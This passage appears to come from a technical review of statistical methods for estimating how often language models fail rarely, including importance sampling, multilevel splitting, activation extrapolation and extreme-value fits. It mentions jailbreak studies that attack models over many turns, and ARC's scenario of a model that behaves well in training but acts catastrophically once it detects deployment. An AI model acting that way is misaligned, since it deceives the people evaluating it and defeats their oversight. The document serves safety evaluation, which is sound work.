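The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. On one question, about 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions where a fraction was 2/7. The researchers use the cross-entropy method to find such values. They first draw versions uniformly, then make the values that are common among the failures more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mix the learned distribution with the original, so that between 10% and 50% of further draws still come from the original.

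This last step, called *defensive mixing*, limits the damage from a bad proposal. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten, so the team will never need more than about ten times as many draws as with direct sampling, however badly the rest of the proposal fits. Defensive mixing doesn't guarantee that a small study will see every kind of failure. In the earlier example, drawing a tenth of the outputs from the original model would raise the frequency of disguised failures only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 71,000.

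With the most answers per vote, the method reduced the number of draws needed for a given precision by a factor of between 1 and about 17 in all but one combination of model and question. The exception was a factor of 156 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a question where failures were especially concentrated. The reduction was usually smaller with fewer answers per vote, because random slips are harder to predict.

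"Five-nines" means 99.999% accuracy, but the lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017%, 17 times what that standard allows. Where they saw no failures in a million trials, they gave an upper bound of 0.00053%. Those trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions, so they weren't independent and the bound is too tight. The method also can't learn anything until some failures turn up by chance. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 uniform draws would have about a 90% chance of finding none.

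### How many human labels this saves

In all four studies a computer judged the outputs, so the measured savings are in model calls. The savings would carry over to human labels if people judged the same outputs, but the outputs drawn to build the proposal may need labels too. Iterative Unalignment generates 38,400 outputs during training and checks each one for the event. If people did all of this checking, the 1-in-9,700 event in the table would take 38,656 labels, more than the 28,999 for direct sampling.

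A cheap judge can do the checking during training. Its mistakes may make the proposal less efficient, but they don't bias the final estimate as long as people label a fresh set of draws and the proposal can still produce every failure. For the same event, this approach would take 256 human labels. A team could also use a judge to choose the settings for a steered model and save its human labels for the final sample.

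As with stratified labelling, large weights magnify human mistakes. In the example with P at 0.0001, the 400 harmless outputs among the 500 draws have an average weight of about 1.25. Wrongly calling one of them a failure adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. If people make this mistake once in 1,000 harmless outputs, the study has a 33% chance of containing at least one. The mistake is easy to spot because the output's weight is 2,500 times that of a genuine failure in this example. If a second check confirms that an output with such a large weight is a failure, the proposal probably undersamples a whole class of failures, and the team needs a better proposal before it can trust the estimate.

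Changing how the model responds, like adding runs per prompt, can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Reducing that uncertainty takes more prompts, or a proposal distribution that draws riskier prompts more often.

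## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels of severity

Importance sampling works only if the team can build a proposal that reaches the failures. *Multilevel splitting*, which engineers call *subset simulation*, works towards them in stages. It starts with ordinary outputs, keeps the most severe tenth, generates more outputs at least as severe as the least severe of those, and repeats this until some are failures. It avoids importance weights, which become uneven as outputs get longer. But it needs a score for how close each harmless output is to being a failure.

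### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Let S be an output's severity score, and let L₁ to L_m be rising thresholds, the last of which marks a failure. An output that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

Pr[S ≥ L_m] = Pr[S ≥ L₁] × Pr[S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[S ≥ L_m | S ≥ L_(m−1)]

where the vertical bar means "given that". A one-in-a-billion failure becomes a chain of nine events, each with a 10% chance. The usual procedure sets the thresholds as it goes:

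1. Draw N outputs from the model and score them all.
2. Set a threshold that a share p0 of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N outputs again, and change each copy with random moves, refusing any move that takes its score below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next threshold would reach the failure level.
5. Multiply together one factor of p0 for each completed level and the share of failures in the last population.

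The moves in step 3 form a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. They must preserve the model's own distribution above the threshold. For outputs of a fixed length, one suitable move is to cut the text at a random point and have the model write the rest again.

If the outputs at each level were independent, the relative variance of the final estimate would be about

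m(1 − p0)/(p0 × N)

For a failure probability of 1 in a billion and a p0 of 0.1, there are nine levels and the formula gives 81/N. A relative standard error of 10% then takes 8,100 outputs per level, or 72,900 in all. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion. The total changes little with p0 within a sensible range. Keeping half the outputs at each level (p0 = 0.5) takes 30 levels and 90,000 outputs, but keeping one in 1,000 (p0 = 0.001) takes three levels and about 900,000 outputs.

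### When the population gets stuck

In practice the outputs aren't independent, because several new ones start from each survivor. With a p0 of 0.1, each chain contains ten outputs. If the average correlation within a chain is 0.5 for passing the next threshold, the design effect is 5.5, and the relative error in the nine-level example rises from 10% to about 22%.

Cutting and rewriting text makes this worse at the higher levels of severity. A cut near the beginning produces an almost entirely new output, which will rarely be severe enough to keep, while a cut near the end is more likely to succeed but changes little. As a result, most accepted rewrites change only the last few words, and many outputs share the same opening.

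Failures in separate regions are a more serious problem, as they are for importance sampling. Suppose again that half of all failures are harmful answers disguised as stories, only 1 in 100,000 ordinary outputs is a story, and no series of small changes turns a plain answer into one. There is a 92% chance that the first 8,100 outputs contain no stories, in which case none can appear later and the estimate will settle at half the true failure probability. Repeating the study may not reveal the error, since there is a two-thirds chance that five separate runs will all miss the stories and give similar estimates.

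The method will discard even a story in the first population if the score rates it as ordinary until its last sentence. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a guide for engineers, warns that the method gives the wrong probability for some shapes of failure region, and that knowing how the system works helps to avoid dramatic errors.

### The score that people can't supply

Scoring all 72,900 outputs in the nine-level example by hand would take one person about seven months of full-time work, at a minute per output. The scoring would also have to happen in nine rounds, because the team can't generate a new population until it has scored the previous one. Most of the early outputs would be harmless, so people would have to rank thousands of them by how close each came to a failure.

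A computer therefore has to do the scoring, and the method then estimates the chance of a high score, which may differ from the chance of a failure that the oracle would recognise. If A is the event that an output passes the last threshold, the two are related by

P = Pr[A] × precision/recall

Precision is the share of outputs in A that are real failures, and recall is another name for sensitivity. In the running example, this gives 1% × 8%/80%, or 0.1%.

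Precision takes few labels to measure because the last population is a sample from A. If people label 300 of those outputs and find 240 failures, precision is about 80%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the outputs are independent. Recall is much harder because the team has no representative sample of failures. If people label 1,000 random outputs from below the threshold and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 0.3% by the rule of three, which is three million times the probability the team is trying to measure. Labelling a few outputs from every level is still worthwhile, because one confirmed failure far below the last threshold would show that the score misses failures much more common than the ones it finds.

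The score also has to rise gradually as an output approaches failure. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent deleted important data, for example, gives every harmless run a score of zero, so the method can't rank them. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the probability, given the text so far, that the output will end in failure. Before the first token, that probability is P, so a team that could calculate it wouldn't need the method. A practical score, like the surrogate in Iterative Unalignment, might track a precursor of the failure, but the method would then be likely to drop, early on, runs that would fail without showing the precursor.

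*A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (Aylwin and Pinto, 2026) describes a related engineering method that saves computation by concentrating its most precise calculations near the failure threshold, where a small error could change whether a case counts as a failure. The equivalent for AI outputs would be to have people label only those that a language-model judge scores as borderline. But the engineering method assumes a known limit on the error in its less precise calculations, and nobody has such a limit for a language-model judge.

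### From engineering to image classifiers

OpenTURNS traces the idea to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on neutron physics. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation for engineering systems in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). Such systems are often designed to fail very rarely. Beck and Zuev note in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) that there is usually no exact formula for the failure probability. But engineers often have a natural severity score, such as how far a building sways in an earthquake.

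Image classifiers also have a graded measure of how close they are to failing. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how often a small random change to an image would make a classifier change its answer. A classifier scores every possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers took the highest score among the other answers and subtracted the score of the original one. The result is negative while the classifier keeps its answer and reaches zero when another answer catches up. Computing this measure takes one run of the network, and it tracks the failure exactly.

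They chose splitting because importance sampling works poorly on inputs with many dimensions, such as images. If a classifier never fails, the thresholds could keep rising forever. The running estimate can only decrease, so they stop once it drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that no failure exists. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the same approach into a test in which a network counts as robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level.

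Applying this to language models requires a severity score and a way to make small changes to text. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) run the method on a model's internal activations, which avoids changing text.

### Very long and repetitive answers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead makes small changes to a list of 200 random numbers. Its method, RARETRAP, converts the numbers into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a separate "surrogate" model. RARETRAP needs only the tested model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

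They measured two failures, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that were almost entirely repetition. The repetition score is

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where D_n is the share of the response's n-grams (runs of n consecutive items) that are distinct, and a score of 0.99 or more counts as a failure. A computer can measure both properties exactly, and each score defines its own failure, so the study needed no human labels and had no recall problem.

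RARETRAP first tests 200 prompts. If at least 20 produce failures, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it increases the first population to 1,000 and starts splitting with a p0 of 0.1, which takes 900 new responses per level. Of the 40 tests on open models, 16 stopped after the first 200 evaluations, and the other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700. The abstract's claim that the method works with as few as 200 evaluations therefore refers to ordinary direct sampling of common failures.

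The table shows some of the cases that needed splitting. All but one used Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The last column shows the largest saving one could expect, because it applies the variance formula to each result as if the outputs at each level were independent.

| Model and failure | Estimated probability | Evaluations used | Direct samples for the same precision, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
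| GPT-OSS-20B, length | 1.8% | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| GPT-5.4, length | 1.3% | 1,900 | 4,800 |
| Qwen3-14B (its own surrogate), repetition | 0.041% | 3,700 | 86,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, length | 0.034% | 3,700 | 103,000 |

For failures that happen 1% to 2% of the time, the saving is small and may not exist. With a correlation of 0.5 within chains, 1,600 direct samples would match the GPT-OSS-20B result. The saving is more convincing for failures rarer than 0.1%, where it would still be about sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same correlation.

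Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times on each of four combinations of model and failure, and compared the estimates with direct sampling. In all four cases, the average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked. They also warn that tied scores can bias the result, for example when two sets of numbers produce the same prompt.

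The probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, which look little like what users type. Switching surrogates changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, and the share fell to about 30% by the fourth level because blocked prompts can't produce long answers. The results can still be used to compare models if the surrogate stays the same. On prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the open models' chance of producing at least 20,000 tokens in an answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

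### Learning the score from examples

Most harmful behaviour has no equivalent of a token count. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to learn such a score from data. They use a neural network to convert each item into a list of numbers, then measure how close it is to known failures. They call each way of measuring this closeness a ruler.

They first tested the method on small changes to images of handwritten digits. Its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a traditional version of subset simulation. But the traditional version had a badly set threshold and estimated an average failure rate of 0.96%, when the true rate was 0.40%. A failure that common isn't hard to measure by direct sampling, since about 25,000 samples would give a relative standard error of 10%.

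For language models, they studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. One model attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewriting its requests over up to 20 turns, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The score came from Llama Guard's internal activations. A ruler that had been among the best for images had an average error of 56.6% here. A simpler one, based on the main direction in which the activations vary, had an error of 2.6%.

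The reference probabilities were themselves uncertain by about 28% on average, so the 2.6% shows only agreement to within the noise. The failures also weren't rare in the data, where attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of users who attack the model, such as 1 in 1,000.

Having plenty of failures also made it practical to measure recall. The method corrects its estimate with the precision and recall formula above, using labelled examples from the distribution it is measuring. If true recall is 80%, about 25 representative failures are enough to measure it with a relative standard error of 10%. When failures happen once in a billion outputs, finding 25 by random sampling would take about 25 billion outputs. The correction didn't carry over to a different style of attack. The error there was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after the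 researchers recalculated precision and recall on new data.

SCARCE also has a guarantee that holds even if the team stops early. With 95% confidence, and under an assumption about the bias at each level, the estimate will be at most 20 times the true probability of reaching the chosen threshold. The guarantee doesn't rule out an estimate that is too low, which is usually the bigger worry for a safety team.

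### Markov chains without levels

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also use a graded score and the cut-and-rewrite move, but they replace the thresholds with a gradual preference for high scores. Their chains draw each output y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(t × S(y))

where p(y) is its probability under the original model and t sets the strength of the preference. They run the chains at ten strengths in each direction, then combine and reweight the results to recover the original distribution. This makes the method a form of importance sampling, though one that needs no trained proposal.

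They tested it on a tiny model that writes children's stories, estimating how often the model would produce text that was very hard to read. The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples and reached scores far beyond any that direct sampling found. But doubling the length of the chains changed some of the extreme estimates by nearly their own size, so the researchers treat these estimates as correct only to an order of magnitude.

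The outputs it found also show that a score can fail to measure what people intended. The readability formula's score rises with the average number of characters per word, and many of the highest-scoring stories were nonsense, with names made of one syllable repeated dozens of times. A person asked to find text too advanced for children would probably have labelled them differently.

Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with known probabilities. Each event was the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in ten tokens from GPT-2. Their score rose as the model became more likely to produce the target. With 128,000 outputs per event, the method estimated a probability of 1 in 1,600 almost exactly, and it gave an estimate of 1 in 135,000 when the true probability was 1 in 87,000. The three rarer targets, which had probabilities from 1 in 560,000 to 1 in 69 million, never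 appeared in the outputs, so the method estimated all three probabilities as zero.

The chains can all miss a target and still pass the standard convergence check, because the check only compares them with one another. A related method repeatedly copied the most promising partly written outputs. It did slightly worse than direct sampling on ten rare targets, because its outputs ended up sharing a few openings.

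The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Dorman and colleagues' method. Yang and colleagues used the same ten preference strengths for every target without tuning, and the strengths were weak. The most common target appeared only 1.7 times as often in the chains as in ordinary outputs, so a stronger preference might have reached the others. Dorman and colleagues had cautioned that when a property is almost always absent, the method needs a smoothly varying substitute that tracks it well. Before treating a zero from such a chain as evidence of safety, a team should check that the same settings can find another event of similar, known rarity.

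## Estimating failure probability from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling and splitting both have to find a failure before they can estimate its probability. *Activation extrapolation* is meant to estimate it without finding one. It records a model's internal activations (the numbers each layer of the network computes) on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure. Wu and Hilton developed two such methods at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

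### A failure that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash shows how this could work. Suppose the model misbehaves only on prompts whose SHA-256 hash starts with 40 zero bits. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that the fastest way to find such a prompt should be to try one after another, which takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. Gradients don't help, because changing one character of the prompt changes about half of the hash's bits. Splitting doesn't help either, because a prompt whose hash starts with 39 zeros is no closer to a failure than any other.

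The probability is still easy to estimate. If each bit is as unpredictable as a coin flip, the chance of 40 zeros is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. This estimate relies on understanding how the model works and assuming that nothing else connects the bits. It could be far too low if a programmer had secretly made the model return all zeros whenever the prompt contained a certain password.

### The Gaussian baseline

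A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and at a temperature of zero it outputs the token with the highest one. *Gaussian Logit Difference*, the simpler of the two methods, records the target token's logit minus the highest logit on each random prompt. The difference is zero if the target wins and negative otherwise. The method then treats these differences as draws from a normal distribution with the same mean m and standard deviation s, and estimates the failure probability as roughly

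Pr[Z ≥ −m/s]

where Z is a standard normal variable.

Small errors in the assumed distribution can change the estimate a lot this far into the tail. If the target typically loses by five standard deviations, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. Overestimating s by 10% raises that to about 1 in 364,000. If the differences follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the true probability is about 1 in 1,500, even with the same mean and standard deviation.

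According to Wu and Hilton's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Alignment Research Center), this baseline was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The paper's fitted correction would have removed any error shared by all the tokens, so the errors probably varied a good deal from token to token.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The second method, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, makes a weaker assumption about shape and a stronger one about independence:

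1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activation vector for each, just before the model converts it into logits.
2. *Whiten* the vectors, which means rescaling and rotating them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and use its direction to split every activation into two parts. Part a lies along that direction, and part b is everything else.
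4. Treat the two parts as independent, and combine every a with every b. This gives n² synthetic activations.
5. Count the share of them that would make the model output the target.

The 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations. A computer can avoid checking each one by sorting the values of a, then finding, for each b, the range of those values that would let the target win.

Suppose the target wins only when a and b both take values in their most extreme 1 in 10,000. If a and b are independent, this happens once in 100 million prompts, so 65,536 direct samples would almost certainly miss it. But those samples should contain six or seven extreme values of each part, and pairing every a with every b should give about 43 successes among 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate has a relative standard error of about 57%, compared with 15% for 4.3 billion independent prompts, because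 the combinations reuse the same few extreme values.

The gain from recombining depends on both parts contributing about equally. If *a* alone determined the outcome, the sample would have to include a value of *a* from the most extreme 1 in 100 million, and recombining wouldn't help.

### When independence fails in the tail

Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but this is a much weaker condition than independence. In the example, independence implies that only 0.01% of prompts with an extreme a also have an extreme b. Suppose the true share is 1%, because one unusual kind of prompt tends to produce both. The failure probability is then one in a million, 100 times the estimate.

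This is almost impossible to detect from the sample. It has six or seven prompts with an extreme a, and there is a 94% chance that none of them has an extreme b. The effect on the overall correlation is far too small to measure. A larger sample reduces the random error but not the bias, unless it is large enough to contain several prompts where both parts are extreme. Those prompts are the failures themselves, so the team would again be relying on direct sampling.

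Quadratic Logit Decomposition can also overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu found that it usually did, and that the overestimation was worse for the rarest tokens. This could happen if, for example, a few odd prompts produce the extreme values of a, but always with a b that prevents the target token from having the highest logit. Recombination would then create failures that no real prompt causes.

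### Why ARC continued after importance sampling won

Importance sampling did better in the 2024 tests, but the Alignment Research Center kept working on activation methods, partly because of cases like the hash.

An estimate based on activations might also help with training, because a developer could adjust the model's weights to lower the estimated probability without finding a failing input. A developer who uses importance sampling to make a failure rarer has to find failing inputs and train on them, which is essentially adversarial training.

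ARC also considers a model that behaves well in training and looks for signs that it has been deployed. Testers may be unable to write a prompt that triggers catastrophic behavior, but they could define a very broad distribution that gives every possible prompt some small probability, and estimate how often the behavior would occur. This is a reasonable case for research on the problem, though it doesn't make the existing estimates more accurate.

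### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Comparing these methods requires a way to score estimates of tiny probabilities. Ordinary squared error is nearly useless, since an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event scores almost perfectly. The Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used avoids this problem. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting their best estimate. But it penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

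An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is why Wu and Hilton needed their fitted correction. Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, stays finite at zero and needs no such correction. Leaving out an optional extra weight for rarer events, it is

P^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt

with the integral running from the true probability P to the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 gives equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

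The choice of ε still affects the importance samplers' scores, because these samplers often return zero. If α is 1.5 and ε is the value used in Parulekar and Liu's main comparison, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 when the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimator on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions. It applies multilevel splitting to activations, which, unlike text, can change smoothly. They whitened 65,536 recorded activations and modeled each coordinate with a Student-t distribution. The severity score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so a score above zero is a failure.

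The method starts with 2,000 recorded activations. At each level, it copies the 40% with the highest scores and applies 900 small random moves to each copy, which tend to shift it towards typical activations. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion token takes about 23 levels.

These are the average losses with equal penalties for high and low estimates:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
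|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Activation-space splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling came first in 2024 but now comes last, probably mostly because the estimates are scored without the fitted correction. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results. Even the best score in the table, a loss of 17, is poor. A method would get that loss if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110.

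Which method does better also depends on how heavily high and low estimates are penalised. With α at 2, which penalises low estimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had average losses of 8, 2,017 and 857 for the three models, compared with 670, about 20,500 and 4,547 for splitting. A safety team might well prefer the method that errs on the high side. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size, even with equal penalties.

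Splitting still requires assuming a shape for the tail, although it doesn't recombine activations. Parulekar and Liu varied that shape for 12 target tokens on each of three prompt distributions. For prompts made of hexadecimal characters, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 1 of the 12 tokens with their usual Student-t distribution, and for 11 with a normal distribution. The usual version treats the coordinates as independent, and a version in which they tend to be extreme together removed the one failure. On the other two prompt distributions, the choice of tail shape made little difference.

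Running the method again wouldn't have exposed these errors, because repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied between tokens by factors of roughly five to 1,000. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and some of the activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any prompt.

### Calculating without samples

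ARC has since moved to simpler networks. In 2025 it reorganised its work around outperforming random sampling, according to Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025). The talk *Low probability estimation* sets out the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure should estimate anything at least as well as random sampling.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this is possible for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts from the known input distribution, rather than running individual inputs through the network, and approximates how each layer changes the means, the covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution.

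To test it on rare events, they estimated how often a unit in the last of four hidden layers would exceed a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, the method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

The independence assumption is close to true here because the weights are random. Training gives weights structure, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling this structure will require information about how training produced the weights. The method also requires a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for real users' prompts. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

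### Using activations only to direct the sampling

It is safer to use activations only to choose where to sample, and to compute the estimate from real outputs. In Liu and colleagues' method, a model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at checkpoints where partial answers with similar activations are grouped. Each group gets the same number of continuations and keeps its total probability weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the activations predict failure poorly. Later in the answer, the method groups by a classifier's score instead.

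The reduction in samples has been modest so far. On one prompt, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 81,000 runs. The best version of the method needed a little under half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the classifier's score throughout was worse than direct sampling, so the activations did help. With 14,336 samples, the estimates still had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the true probability.

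Every output comes from the original model, so a team can also judge the same outputs again if its definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about 6.6 times as common. Their estimates from the reused outputs were mostly within 2% of the reference value, while two methods that sample from an altered distribution were about 60% off.

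### From tokens to human judgement

Activation extrapolation needs no human labels in these tests because the final activation determines which token the model will output. No similar rule identifies a harmful answer, because harm depends on hundreds of tokens and on what they mean. ARC acknowledges that a developer could block a single worrying token with a filter, and that the behaviours worth worrying about involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

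ARC suggests using a second model to define such events formally. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. The estimate would then be the probability that GPT-4 answers yes, and converting it into a rate of real bugs would require GPT-4's precision and recall on these rare cases. With importance sampling, people could at least measure precision by reading the flagged outputs, but they couldn't do this with activation extrapolation because its synthetic activations have no corresponding text.

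People can still check the method on failures common enough to count, such as those in 1 of every 1,000 outputs. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition became less accurate as events became rarer, so an accurate estimate at 1 in 1,000 wouldn't show that an estimate of 1 in a million is right.

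## Extrapolating beyond the labelled data with extreme-value theory

Activation-space splitting has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. Extreme-value theory narrows the choice because, far enough out, the tails of most familiar distributions follow one family of curves. A team can therefore fit a curve from this family to its highest scores and extend it to rarer ones. This takes no new labels, but it works only if the tail continues to follow the fitted curve.

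### Limits for maxima and for excesses

Suppose a team draws n independent scores from one distribution, keeps the highest, and repeats this many times. The maxima drift as n grows, so the theorem for maxima allows the team to shift and rescale them. If their distribution then settles into any fixed form other than a single point, it must be (up to shift and scale)

Pr[maximum ≤ x] = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

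for some number ξ, wherever 1 + ξx is positive. When ξ is 0, this becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. Fisher and Tippett established the result and Gnedenko later formalised it, according to *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on spotting defects in industrial products. Normal, exponential, uniform and Student-t scores all meet the condition, but some distributions of whole-number counts don't.

The theorem for excesses holds under the same condition and is usually more practical, because it uses every score above a high threshold u instead of one score per batch. As u rises towards the highest possible score, the amounts by which scores exceed it approach a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

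Pr[Z > u + y, given Z > u] ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale in the same units as the score, and ξ is the same number as before. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ).

The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly high scores become rare. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2.3σ to the score. If ξ is positive, each tenfold drop adds more than the last. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example, has a ξ of 0.2. If ξ is negative, no score can be more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

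The fit also gives a tail mean, which random labels alone can't bound when losses have no upper limit. For ξ below 1, the average loss beyond a level q above the threshold is

q + [σ + ξ(q − u)]/(1 − ξ)

If ξ is 1 or more, the tail mean is infinite.

### How far 1,000 labels reach

Suppose people give 1,000 outputs a continuous severity score, and 50 of the scores exceed u. If φ is the share of outputs above u, the level that one output in N exceeds is

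Q(N) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(N × φ)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ × ln(N × φ) when ξ is 0. The table shows how far above the threshold this level is, in multiples of σ.

| Level exceeded by one output in | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 million | 4.4 | 10.8 | 38.5 |

Fifty exceedances are too few to tell these shapes apart. With k exceedances, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.14 when k is 50 and ξ is near zero. An estimate of zero then has a 95% interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.28. Even if σ were known exactly, the one-in-100,000 level could be anywhere from 3σ to 35σ above the threshold. Narrowing that range to between 7.2σ and 10.1σ would take about 2,500 exceedances, which would require 50,000 labels.

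The uncertainty looks even larger when the team estimates how often outputs reach a given severity. Suppose an output becomes catastrophic at 10 scale units above the threshold. About 1 output in 4,900 is that bad if ξ is 0.2, and about 1 in 440,000 if ξ is 0. If ξ is −0.2, such outputs are impossible.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more exceedances, which reduces the random error. But the theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, so a low threshold can bias the fit.

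Normally distributed scores show the trade-off. Their true ξ is 0, but a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as the top 5% has a ξ of about −0.13. This fit puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, but the true level is 4.26. Scores pass 4.06 about once in 41,000 outputs, about 2.5 times as often as the fit implies. Fitting only the top 1% reduces the error to a factor of about 1.25, but with 1,000 labels that leaves ten scores, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.3.

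Analysts usually try several thresholds and pick the lowest one above which the estimate of ξ stays roughly constant. With only a few dozen exceedances, the estimates vary so much that this threshold is hard to identify.

### Why the method needs a continuous score

Like multilevel splitting, a tail fit needs a graded score. With yes-or-no labels, every failure has the same score, and a pool with no failures has no tail to fit.

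A severity scale from 0 to 10 helps a little, but ties are still common. Scores from a judge or reward model can be continuous. A fit to these scores predicts how often they will be high. To convert that into a rate of real failures, the team needs to know the judge's precision and recall among outputs more extreme than any it has labelled.

Jones and colleagues instead use the per-prompt failure probability, which varies continuously even though each verdict is a yes or no.

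In the running example, measuring the failure probability of each of the 1,000 prompts by hand, to the nearest percentage point, would mean labelling all 100,000 outputs.

### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast score can never convert to a probability above 100%.

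They assume that the scores have an exponential upper tail, so that plotting the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score gives a straight line:

ln Pr[score > ψ] = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores among the m prompts they evaluate. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting it back gives the quantile Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

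On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted quantile p is 1 in a million for 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts, so −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two further drops of a third give a failure probability of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The line predicts the results of trying new prompts, unlike the Beta model for repeated runs, which predicts the results of more attempts at the same prompts.

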